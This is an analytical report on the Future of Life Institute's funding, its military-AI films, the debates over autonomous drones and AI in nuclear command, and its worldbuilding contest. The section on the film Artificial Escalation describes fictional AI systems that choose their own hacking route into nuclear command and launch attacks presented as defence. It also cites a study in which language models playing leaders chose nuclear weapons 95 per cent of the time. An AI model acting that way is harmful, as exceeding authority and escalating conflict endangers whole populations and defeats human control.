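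Donations from everyone except Lightcone have almost vanished. They totaled $36,821 in 2025, enough to pay for about seven hours of FLI's work. FLI writes on its finances page that it "continually seeks to diversify its funding base" and that it did "limited fundraising" in 2025, but its audited accounts for the year record no fundraising activities. With Lightcone's backing, FLI has little need to ask the public for money. But small donors can't put pressure on FLI by leaving, because losing their donations would barely affect it.

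### Why FLI's balance sheet misleads

At the end of 2025 FLI had net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about a month at that year's rate of spending. Siviq's automated comparison of the latest return with the one for 2021 shows a 99 per cent fall in net assets. These figures alone do not show that FLI had used up Buterin's gift or was close to running out of money.

Lightcone holds much of the gift. The most recent figures are on Kindora's page *Lightcone Foundation*, which doesn't label them. If they are in the same order as on Kindora's page for FLI, Lightcone had assets of $174.4 million, yearly revenue of $9.7 million and expenses of $34.1 million. Kindora dates the figures to 2026, but that can't be right because the newest grants match those in FLI's accounts for 2023 and 2024. The asset figure is therefore probably from the end of 2024, and is about 34 times FLI's own net assets at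 that time.

Lightcone gave away $46.0 million in 2023 and 2024 together:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---:|
| FLI | $25,300,000 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $10,750,000 |
| Improve the News Foundation | $8,003,000 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | $1,890,000 |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | $40,000 |

Lightcone's assets rose by $26.7 million over these two years even though it paid out $46.0 million in grants, so it must have gained at least $72 million. FLI's 2023 grant supplied $6.5 million of that. US share prices rose steeply in both years, so investment gains could account for most of the rest, but Kindora's figures don't rule out further gifts.

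Adding the net assets of FLI, Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation gives a fuller picture, provided the figures are for the same date. Adding their spending would count Lightcone's $45.2 million grant to FLI twice, once when Lightcone gave it and again when FLI spent it. About 45 per cent of what Lightcone gave away in 2023 and 2024 went to other organisations, so its remaining assets can't all be assumed to be for FLI.

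### What FLI means by an endowment

FLI writes on its finances page that part of Buterin's gift "serves as an endowment" and gives it long-term stability. Most people would take this to mean that FLI invests a permanent sum and funds its work from the returns. In the strict sense, an endowment is money a donor gives on condition that the charity keeps it invested, either permanently or for a fixed period. The charity can't later decide to spend it all, and a court or a state's attorney general can enforce the condition.

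FLI has no donor-restricted endowment. Buterin set no conditions on his gift, and at the end of 2025 FLI had no assets with donor restrictions. Elsewhere on the same page, FLI uses the more exact phrase "funds functioning as an endowment". Accountants also call this a quasi-endowment, meaning money that a board has chosen to set aside and can choose to spend at any time.

Even that description is hard to reconcile with what FLI and Lightcone have told the tax authority. Charities must state on Form 990 whether they have an endowment or a quasi-endowment, directly or through a related organisation. Lightcone answered no for 2022, and FLI answered no for 2024. A charity that answers yes must publish five years of figures for the fund, including gifts, investment results and withdrawals, which is the information missing here. "No" could be the correct answer if the two boards never formally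 designated the money as a quasi-endowment, but then what FLI publicly calls an endowment would have no special status.

In its 2022 return, Lightcone classed all $147.7 million as donor-restricted, although FLI had classed the same money as free of donor restrictions. For Lightcone, the donor was FLI rather than Buterin. Lightcone doesn't describe the restriction, which was probably that it must use the money for the Future of Life Foundation's mission. Whatever the restriction was, it offers outsiders little protection, because four of FLI's five directors made up Lightcone's entire board.

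Lightcone's rate of spending doesn't look like an endowment's either. Charities that want a fund to last for ever usually spend 4 or 5 per cent of it a year. Lightcone's payments to FLI in 2025 came to 26 per cent of the assets Lightcone held at the end of 2024. If it paid FLI the same amount every year and made no investment gains, those assets would last less than four years, and less if it also kept supporting other groups. The group could have another large reserve if the untraced $180.9 million went to a related organisation.

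Spending the money quickly may be right. If FLI is correct that the next few years will decide how safely people develop advanced AI, money it saves for 2040 will do little good. But then the fund is a campaign budget for a few years, and FLI shouldn't describe it as a source of long-term stability.

### Buterin's objection and what it reveals about the gift

Buterin's gift to FLI was unconditional, which matters more now that the two disagree. On 13 March 2026 he publicly distanced himself from FLI's political work in a long post on the social network X. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports his complaint that FLI had moved away from the broad roadmap that won him over in 2021 and turned mainly to cultural and political action.

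Buterin also described the reasons FLI had given him. FLI said the situation had changed since 2021. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can do, now seemed close, and somebody had to counter the large AI companies' huge lobbying budgets.

He was not persuaded. He feared that big, well-funded political campaigns have unintended effects and "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". One of his examples was building limits into AI models and into machines that make biological material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. He thought that people would easily find ways around such limits, and that governments might then ban open-source systems, whose code anyone can use and change, or give a single approved company control of the technology. He wrote that policies like this "make the rest of the world your enemy".

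Buterin would rather fund defensive technology, which helps people stay safe even if powerful AI spreads widely. He cited about $40 million he had recently committed to secure hardware and other systems for privacy and cybersecurity. That is slightly less than Lightcone gave FLI in 2025.

Some of this criticism fits FLI better than the rest. FLI's best-known demand is a ban on superintelligence for every developer, rather than added safeguards or support for one chosen company. A government would need strong powers to enforce such a ban, and Buterin is right to ask who would hold them. FLI has a good partial answer to his alternative, because secure hardware does nothing to stop AI companies from lobbying against safety laws. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about how soon superintelligence will arrive. FLI's case for seeking a law now, even an imperfect one, is stronger if superintelligence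 is a few years away than if it is decades away, which would leave time to build defences first.

Buterin's claim that FLI changed course is mostly fair, judging by the plans it announced in 2021. But FLI had campaigned on nuclear and autonomous weapons years before the gift, so he could have expected some advocacy, though not on this scale.

His objection is good evidence that he doesn't control FLI, since a donor with real influence over it would probably not have needed to complain on social media. FLI writes on its finances page that he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making", and its conduct supports this. It launched the Pro-Human AI Declaration in the month of his post and was still campaigning in November, after the midterm elections.

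The evidence is limited because FLI had received all of Buterin's money almost five years earlier. It could ignore him and lose only the chance of another gift. A charity that had to ask the same donor for money every year might have behaved differently, regardless of its rules on independence.

Buterin cannot take the money back or move it to defensive technology. A state attorney general can intervene if directors use charitable funds for private benefit or outside the charity's purposes, but not because a donor dislikes a campaign. The directors of FLI and Lightcone decide how the money is used. In 2022, all four Lightcone directors also sat on FLI's board, where they could outvote Krakovna, its only other member.

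## Making the films Slaughterbots and Artificial Escalation

FLI has paid for three short fictional films about military AI, all produced by a company in Manchester, England, that has used the names Space Digital and Space Film & VFX. FLI made the two later films after Buterin's gift. It released each film around the time of a UN meeting on the danger the film depicts.

| | *Slaughterbots* | *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* | *Artificial Escalation* |
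|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2017 | November 2021 | July 2023 |
| Danger | Tiny drones that hunt people | The same weapons in the hands of any armed group | AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons |
| Demand | A ban on autonomous weapons | A treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people | Hard limits on AI in nuclear command |
| UN meeting | First formal talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Review of the convention on conventional weapons, Geneva | Security Council's first meeting on AI, New York |

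### Who wrote, produced and paid for the films

The idea for *Slaughterbots* came from Russell, not FLI. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about man-made dangers, he recalled meeting a senior US defence official who assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never worried about that. He was afraid that a few people could launch as many of these weapons as they could buy, and he thought a video would explain this better than he had.

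Russell wrote a one-page outline for *Slaughterbots* and happened to meet people who could produce a film. They wrote the script, keeping little of his outline, and thought up the sales pitch that opens the film. FLI funded the film once they had roughly agreed on the script. Matt Wood is credited as the writer, Stewart Sugg directed and Matt Nelson produced. Space Digital did all the post-production and generated every drone by computer, including the one that sits in an actor's hand, according to MediaCityUK's *Space Digital produces US hit short film 'Slaughterbots'*.

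Descriptions of *Slaughterbots* disagree about who commissioned it. Director Stewart Sugg's page, *Viral Short*, names FLI, while the shortfil.ms summary, *Slaughterbots* (2017), credits "a coalition of AI researchers and advocacy organizations" without naming FLI. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that wants a treaty, hosted the UN event where Russell showed the film, but FLI is the only funder he mentions.

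In Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots*, Nelson said the company made the sequel in seven weeks, including developing the script, filming in Hungary, Dubai and the UK, and finishing the visual effects. For *Artificial Escalation*, FLI also published a detailed backstory with references and a policy primer, and three of its leaders wrote an accompanying article.

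None of the films appears to have a public budget. *Slaughterbots* probably cost well under half a million dollars, since the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent roughly that much on all its outreach in 2017. FLI's accounts don't provide a useful upper limit for the other two films. It put media and outreach at 15 per cent of its $4.4 million budget for 2022, or about $660,000, but it released neither film that year.

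### The plots and the demands

*Slaughterbots* begins as a product launch. The head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. It does some tricks and then blows a hole in a mannequin's skull. He says nuclear weapons are obsolete and $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones on politicians at the US Capitol and, according to War on the Rocks, on students in British lecture halls who had shared certain political posts. At the end, Russell speaks to the viewer for about 40 seconds. He says the film shows the results of combining and shrinking "technologies that we already have", and asks for help in stopping them.

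The sequel shows more attacks on civilians. In *Special Newsletter*, FLI's announcement of the film, Jones (2021) writes that the weapons have become the favourite tool of armies and of "any group seeking to achieve scalable violence". The demand is more specific than in the first film. FLI took it from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a binding treaty that includes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. FLI asked viewers to sign an Amnesty International petition for such a treaty.

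Jones also wrote that armies had used "slaughterbots" in battle since 2017, without giving an example. He may have meant Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces there had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a drone had picked a human target by itself, or that anyone had died that way. The Kargu-2 also weighs several kilograms, much more than the drone in the film.

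*Artificial Escalation* is set in 2032. The United States and China have both built AI into their nuclear command systems, and a stray drone near Taiwan leads to a nuclear war that neither side wants. Aguirre, Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky, who runs FLI's futures programme, wrote an accompanying article, *'Artificial Escalation'* (2023), for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It came out the day before the Security Council met. They called the use of AI in nuclear command "a terrible idea" and asked governments to "set hard limits". Tegmark told TIME that the film shows how AI could escalate a conflict faster than people can assess and defuse it.

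### Presenting fiction as if it were real

All three films show an invented near future as though it were already happening, and FLI attaches a real demand to each. The details can be elaborate. For example, the fictional company StratoEnergetics has a working website and returns in *Artificial Escalation* as the supplier of the US military's AI.

There is a good case for making fictional films about autonomous weapons. The feature that worries Russell most is hard to explain in a policy paper. He compared it to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because software does the work. If software chooses whom to kill, an attacker no longer needs one person for each weapon. A film can make this obvious in a few minutes. Military planners also write fictional scenarios, because there is no data on a war that hasn't happened. *Drone Swarms*, a study that the US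 government published, opens with *Slaughterbots* and then states that its technology "is not theoretical".

But a detailed story can feel more likely than it is. Suppose a plot has nine steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before. The chance that all nine happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself nine times, or about 13 per cent. A viewer who found every step believable could easily come away with a much higher figure in mind. (This doesn't show that the danger is small, because other chains of events could end just as badly.)

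A fictional film can also make a factual claim that nobody has to defend. The head of StratoEnergetics boasts that nothing can stop his drones, and no character argues with him. Most viewers heard only the boast, but when Crowder asked Russell whether it was true or just salesmanship, Russell said "of course, he would say that", and added that he knew of no effective defence either.

Some early critics disliked the whole approach. Portside reposted a commentary from November 2017 under the heading "Overactive Imagination Risks Panic and Distress". The most useful criticism, though, addressed the film's assumptions about weapons and governments.

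### The argument between Scharre and Russell

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group behind the US policy on autonomous weapons and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In December 2017 he attacked *Slaughterbots* in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, writing that it "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. The article's opening, which contains both quotes, is also on CNAS's site as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017).

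Scharre accepted that the technology exists. He objected to four assumptions about how people would use it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody has an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

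Scharre also doubted that a treaty would help. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They still thought it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and they argued that Scharre's view of treaties did not fit the historical record. They called it wishful thinking, at best, to hope that an unregulated arms race would make people safer.

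The war in Ukraine has since shown that Scharre was too sceptical about mass production. Russia and Ukraine build small explosive drones in enormous numbers. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, puts the price of one at about $500 and attributes 80 per cent of the war's casualties to drones. But neither side has used them as the film predicted. Longreads reports that humans direct the drones that target people in Ukraine. A pilot usually steers each drone by video at a soldier or a vehicle, though on some models software takes over for the last stretch once the pilot has chosen the target.

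The film's drones also differ from real ones in size. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2022), a fully autonomous drone then had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry the necessary computer and battery. Special low-power chips could shrink it to a few centimetres, and a million such drones would fit in a shipping container. In 2017, Russell guessed that an all-out wartime programme could produce the film's weapon in less than two years. No government is known to have tried. One part of the film has held up in a test. In 2018, the Swiss government's drone centre fired a 3-gram shaped charge at a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving.

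Each side was partly right about defences. Scharre wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the film's drones. Soldiers in Ukraine now hang nets over roads and vehicles, though people laughed at his idea. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* (2025) lists physical barriers as a countermeasure, along with electronic jamming and shooting drones down. All of these save lives, but the casualty figures show how many drones still get through. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so it would do little against the film's autonomous drones, which don't need one. Better jamming also gives armies a reason to make their drones more autonomous.

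Scharre's forecast about terrorists has held up better than the film's. In his final reply in February 2018, Scharre pointed to an attack by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and predicted more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy. He did not expect attacks by groups outside government to reach the scale of mass destruction. The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* gives an estimate of 65 such groups with sophisticated drone weapons. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* describes almost daily drone attacks by groups that Iran supplies. No attack like the film's massacre of students is publicly known to have happened.

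One reason may be that terrorists have easier methods, such as trucks and rifles. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* largely accepts this, but argues that a state could use a container full of drones to threaten a large part of a city. Ukraine has come closest to showing how such an attack might begin. In June 2025 its security service hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked military airfields, though pilots flew the drones and the targets were bombers.

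Russell and Scharre were closer on this point than their titles suggest. Russell told Crowder that a group with a few dozen drones may as well fly them by hand, and that autonomy only matters for attacks with many thousands of drones. Scharre conceded that nobody could keep the parts for a crude autonomous weapon away from terrorists. By the time the sequel came out, he was telling a reporter that drones level "the playing field between the U.S. and terrorist groups" (quoted in CNAS, 2021).

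They disagreed most about the value of a treaty. Scharre argued that a ban would not stop terrorists from building their own weapons and might not cover the ones in the film, which pick out their victims quite precisely. Russell pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical weapons are easy to make, and Syria used them, but the treaty stopped countries from mass-producing them. It also made chemical companies check who was placing large orders. Russell wanted drone makers to do the same and to use software to limit where a drone can fly. He accepted that people could get round such measures.

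FLI's sequel dealt with one of Scharre's objections. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would clearly cover the drones in the film, however precise they are. His other doubt is harder to answer. A treaty can make a weapon shameful and expensive in peacetime, but states that feel threatened may leave it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because of the threat from Russia. The chemical weapons treaty has lasted better, perhaps because armies find chemical weapons much less useful than mines or drones. Small drones are now central to how Russia and Ukraine fight, so a ban would probably fare more like the landmine treaty, unless it exempted piloted drones.

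Scharre ended the exchange politely, writing in CNAS (2018) that people who agree on what engineers can build may still disagree about how politicians and institutions will respond. The Future of Life Institute later interviewed him at length on its podcast.

### What nuclear command and control does

*Artificial Escalation* is about nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, the system a country uses to decide on a nuclear strike and carry it out. Satellites and radars look for incoming missiles. Officers judge whether a warning is real and pass it up to the country's leader, who in the United States is the president. Secure channels then carry any order to crews in submarines, aircraft and missile silos.

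The time available is short because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less. Some countries plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. A false alarm is most dangerous under that policy, since nobody can call a missile back.

AI could be used in this system to sort sensor data, suggest responses, guard computer networks or, in theory, give the order to fire. These uses carry very different risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), the primer that came with the film, cites an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear danger. The analysis found that AI might make some tasks safer, especially communication, but that most uses would have uncertain or harmful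 effects. FLI noted that the primer reviewed other people's work and did not represent FLI's own position. The article in the *Bulletin* made much more sweeping claims.

### How the war starts in *Artificial Escalation*

FLI set out the whole plot of *Artificial Escalation* almost minute by minute in the film's backstory. The US system, called TLDR, learned its job from simulations and the advice of human experts. China has a similar system. The table lists the main steps, with times in US Mountain Time.

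| Time | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2:18 | A Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. Taiwan shoots it down. | Commanders, from options that TLDR offers |
| 2:22–2:26 | China tests an AI hacking tool on Taiwan's network. It spreads to US systems and gets into NC3 through a fax machine in Nebraska. | Commanders approve the test; the tool picks its route |
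| 2:27 | TLDR detects the intrusion and asks for a higher alert. | An operator accepts |
| 2:28 | The two sides' monitoring systems react to each other. US missile defences get ready, and China starts moving and shielding its missiles. | Software alone |
| 2:29–2:34 | China's software floods US systems with false data. TLDR launches cyber "defences" that are really attacks, and the US goes to its second-highest alert level. | Software, with people approving |
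| 2:36–2:43 | A Chinese underwater drone moves closer to the submarine USS *Nebraska*. The crew fires a decoy, the drone blows itself up to avoid capture, and the submarine sinks. | Commanders order the approach; the drone sets off its own explosives |
| 2:50–3:15 | The US disables 176 Chinese warheads with a cyberattack. | The president |
| 3:00–3:30 | Taiwan fires 34 cruise missiles at the mainland. They carry ordinary explosives but could carry nuclear ones. | Taiwan's commanders |
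| 3:51 | China takes this for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces and launches 376 warheads. The US fires back. | National leaders |

More than a thousand warheads reach their targets. Smoke then blocks the sun, food production falls to 27 per cent of its former level, and nearly 8 billion people starve. This last figure looks too high even by the Future of Life Institute's own account. On its *Artificial Escalation* web page, the institute states that nuclear winter could kill two in three people, or between 5 and 6 billion.

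In *Artificial Escalation*, people approve most of the important steps toward nuclear war because the software's advice seems reasonable or because they don't know what the other side's software is doing. No AI system ever decides to start the war. Speed also matters less than FLI suggests in its publicity. The purely automatic exchange at 2:28 lasts about 24 seconds, but China launches more than an hour after the submarine sinks. Leaders have time to talk, but they have no line of communication that they trust.

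The plot also depends on several bad decisions unrelated to AI. In the backstory, the US gives Taiwan missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and refuses inspections. China drops its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and adopts launch on warning. FLI calls both choices unwise. If either government had chosen differently, the same software errors might have caused only a scare and the loss of a submarine.

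### Which steps have evidence behind them

The step in which people trust the machine too much has the best support. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, and their crews fired, killing three airmen. The most famous counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer warning of US missiles to be false. Petrov had reasons for his doubt, including how few missiles the system reported. An officer who can't see how an AI system reached its advice has less information for judging whether it is right.

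FLI's example of software on two sides driving each other to extremes is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automatic trading caused US share prices to collapse suddenly. The article in the *Bulletin* puts the loss at trillions of dollars in under an hour. The usual estimate is about $1 trillion, and most of it came back within the hour, partly because one futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds. The crash is good evidence that interacting programs can behave in ways that no one intended. It also suggests a simple remedy, building pauses into the system. A pause is much harder to arrange between enemies, since the side that waits may fear losing its weapons.

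Real events also make the film's failure of communication plausible. In February 2023, five months before the film came out, the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country, and China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart. This looks a lot like the film's opening, but nothing worse followed. A stray aircraft and a refused call are clearly not enough to start a war, so the war in the film depends on the later steps.

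Those later steps are more speculative. Nobody outside government can say whether a hacker could reach US nuclear command through connected military networks, let alone through a fax machine. FLI's later paper *AI and Nuclear* argues that AI makes such attacks more likely by finding unknown software flaws and by helping to deceive or blackmail officials. This is plausible, but it concerns attackers' abilities, not the weaknesses of nuclear systems. The sinking of the *Nebraska* also needs several unlikely things to happen together. China's adoption of launch on warning is easier to believe, because the Pentagon has reported for years that China is moving toward that policy.

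*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) discusses newer evidence from a King's College London study in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played national leaders in simulated crises and chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The figure is alarming, but a model in a simulation faces no real consequences, and the result may depend heavily on how the researchers set up the game. The study matters for the film mainly because a system that tends to choose nuclear weapons could give dangerous advice.

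The university game closest to the film's story took place in December 2023. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes how George Mason University set human players, acting as the US National Security Council, against a council run by generative AI. Both had to respond to growing Chinese pressure in the Taiwan Strait, and the game compared their decisions. To test the central claim of *Artificial Escalation*, researchers would instead need to give officers AI advice that is sometimes badly wrong, put them under time pressure, and count how often they follow the advice.

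Singer, a specialist in the future of war, thinks no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. He argues in AI Frontiers that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Despite the article's title, its argument is very close to the film's.

Others object that FLI's demand is too broad. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests that AI in early warning systems could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that leaders who refuse to use AI for analysis will rely on narrower evidence. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Michael Depp return to their argument of two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

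These critics have a point against the blanket claim in FLI's article. A program that checks a warning against a second set of sensors might have stopped the film's war at 2:28. The case for strict limits is strongest where software can, by itself, change a country's nuclear alert level or move its weapons, because the other side can see those actions and may respond.

### Where the policies stand now

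No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force yet. UN delegates had been discussing the subject informally since 2014, before any of the three films came out. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where countries decide by consensus, so a single country can block progress. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that Russia was the most likely to do so. The review conference held after the sequel's release ended in December 2021 with an agreement to keep talking.

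UN Secretary-General António Guterres then used the Security Council's meeting on AI to call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Hollywood Talks AI*, a newsletter from July 2023. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia voting against. The United States voted in favour that time but against a similar resolution a year later. The convention's group of experts had until the next review conference, scheduled for November 2026, to propose the elements of an agreement. Even if the conference decided to begin negotiations, a treaty would still be years away. Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years of the first film at less than even, and about a year of that period remains.

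The United States has no general ban on autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires them to be designed so that commanders can use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which gives the Pentagon much discretion over what counts as appropriate.

Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2023, three months before *Artificial Escalation*, members of both parties proposed a bill to put a similar rule into law. Common Dreams' *Bipartisan US Bill Aims to Prevent AI From Launching Nuclear Weapons* describes the bill, which would have stopped AI from launching a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Senator Ed Markey also offered it as an amendment that July, and Fox News reported that Kai Bird, a biographer of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had endorsed it.

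The bill did not pass in that Congress. In December 2024 Congress included a weaker statement in its annual defence law, declaring that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A month earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country is required to let the other verify that it is complying.

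These commitments would not prevent the war in *Artificial Escalation*, where humans already make the final decision. FLI's primer lists measures that would deal more directly with bad advice and automatic alerts, such as strict rules for AI in early warning, a requirement that launch decisions never rest on a single source of information, and better crisis hotlines. FLI has continued to support expert discussion of the subject. It funded the meeting behind the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) and was a partner in a second meeting in February 2026, which the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises. Participants at the second meeting also considered how AI could reduce nuclear risks, a possibility the film leaves out.

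## Running contests for stories and imagined futures

On 1 January 2022, weeks after releasing its second *Slaughterbots* film, FLI opened its Worldbuilding Contest for stories about a good future. Novelists and screenwriters use "worldbuilding" to mean working out the politics, technology and history of an invented place before setting a story there. Entrants had to do this for the real world in 2045, assuming that people had built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and survived it.

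FLI's reasons for the contest were in some tension with its film-making. In its EA Forum announcement, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, it warned that vivid pictures of a danger, "as dystopic films do", can make people react to the possibility of a disaster, however unlikely, and turn against a technology altogether. FLI wanted hopeful messages to set beside the frightening ones, but thought the hopeful ones were hard to write because so few people had tried to describe a good future with AGI.

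### What a prize buys that a commission doesn't

For *Slaughterbots*, FLI roughly agreed on a script with the makers and then paid for one film. With a prize, a funder describes what it wants, lets anyone attempt it and pays only for the entries it likes best. This suits a funder that doesn't yet know what a good answer looks like. FLI had no detailed picture of a good future, and a commissioned film would have given it only one writer's idea of one.

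FLI also hoped to find ideas for laws and institutions, and to meet people outside its usual circle, especially artists. It had some reason to expect useful ideas. In 2019, 40 or 50 people at an FLI meeting, the Augmented Intelligence Summit, had tried a similar exercise and imagined AI assistants legally bound to act in their user's interest, as doctors and lawyers are. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre said that this had led to two published papers.

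A contest gives the funder variety but less control over the work. FLI could deny an entry a prize but couldn't send it back for another draft, and amateurs working in their spare time will on average produce weaker work than a professional studio. People who win nothing also do most of the work, unpaid. Those who need payment in advance tend to stay away, so a contest mainly attracts people who can afford to work for free.

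### The rules for 2045

Every entrant had to accept the same facts about 2045:

- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- The world has avoided large wars and every other kind of global disaster.
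- Life is no dystopia, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as a human at every task. Aguirre said FLI had kept the rest of the world close to the present so that entrants would concentrate on what AI changes. He acknowledged some tension between such powerful AI and such a familiar world, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

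The rules settled a good deal in advance. Nobody could enter a world that had prospered by deciding not to build AGI, for example.

The Future of Life Institute's contest page, *Worldbuilding competition*, lists four required parts for each entry. Entrants wrote a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022 to 2045. They also wrote two short stories, each about one day in one person's life, and answered 14 questions, such as how their world had avoided an AI arms race and how long its richest and poorest people lived. The stories and answers together could run to about 5,700 words. The fourth part was a picture, video, piece of music or other work that wasn't text.

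Several people on the EA Forum disliked the last requirement, because good writers are often poor artists. One suggested that FLI hire a single illustrator for all the published worlds, which would also have made them look like a series. FLI preferred to encourage people to form teams.

### Entries, judging and prize money

FLI received 144 entries from 352 people in 44 countries. The judges took about a month to choose 20 finalists. FLI then published the finalists' worlds online for another month of public comment, and the judges used the comments in ranking them. Jones (2022) announced the winners in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* on 1 July, about two weeks later than planned.

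The size of the prize fund depends on who is describing it. FLI advertised both "$100,000+" and "up to $100,000", while an *IEEE Spectrum* article, reposted as technology24foryou's *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), put it at up to $140,000. The basic prizes were much smaller:

| Prize | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
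| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Judges' extra prizes | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$60,000 to $70,000** |

FLI paid larger prizes to teams so that people wouldn't lose too much by sharing. A team of five got twice the solo prize, or two-fifths of it per member. If every winner had been a team of five, FLI would have paid $140,000, which is presumably where the magazine's figure came from.

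FLI can't have paid that much, because the overall winner worked alone. A team of seven took one of the second prizes, so FLI can't have paid as little as $60,000 either. If doubling was the maximum, it paid between $70,000 and $120,000. That is about $490 to $830 per entry, or $3,500 to $6,000 for each of the 20 worlds it published. It is at most a quarter of the $484,000 or so that FLI spent on awards and prizes in 2022.

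If each of the 352 entrants spent only 20 hours on an entry, FLI paid an average of $10 to $17 per hour of work, and most entrants got nothing.

The team of seven came from two research centres at Cambridge, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER announced the award in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). FLI's annual report for 2022 also lists a $1 million grant to CSER, so one of the three largest prizes went partly to researchers at a centre that FLI was already funding with far more money.

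### Could anyone obey the rules and be realistic?

The comments under FLI's announcement include a long argument about whether the contest was a good idea. One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and so thought no plausible story could satisfy the rules. On this view, if AI systems can improve AI, five years is long enough to overturn every industry and any balance of power between countries.

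One of the people responsible for the rules replied that they had wanted a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting", and had changed one thing at a time. The organiser pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave about a 20 per cent chance that the rapid change would take more than 60 months to arrive. This was a fair answer to anyone who called the scenario impossible, but it also means that FLI had chosen an unlikely case, and adding world peace made it less likely still.

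A commenter with the username kokotajlod worried that entrants would make their worlds turn out well by changing things nobody can control, such as how fast AI improves or how hard it is to make safe. The commenter compared this to asking in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID-19. Writers would have invented a less infectious virus and better masks. A government that planned from these stories might have chosen lockdowns strict enough to do harm but too weak to stop the disease. The commenter had no objection to optimism itself, and advised FLI to tell entrants that people's actions could be as ambitious as they liked but the background facts had to be realistic.

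This mattered because FLI planned to look for real policies in the entries. An organiser agreed that good outcomes are more interesting when people bring them about than when they happen by luck, and promised to consider changing the rules. The critics later got some support from a contestant whose entry, *Hall of Mirrors*, won a third prize. In an FLI podcast episode about that world, the contestant called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop so fast and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

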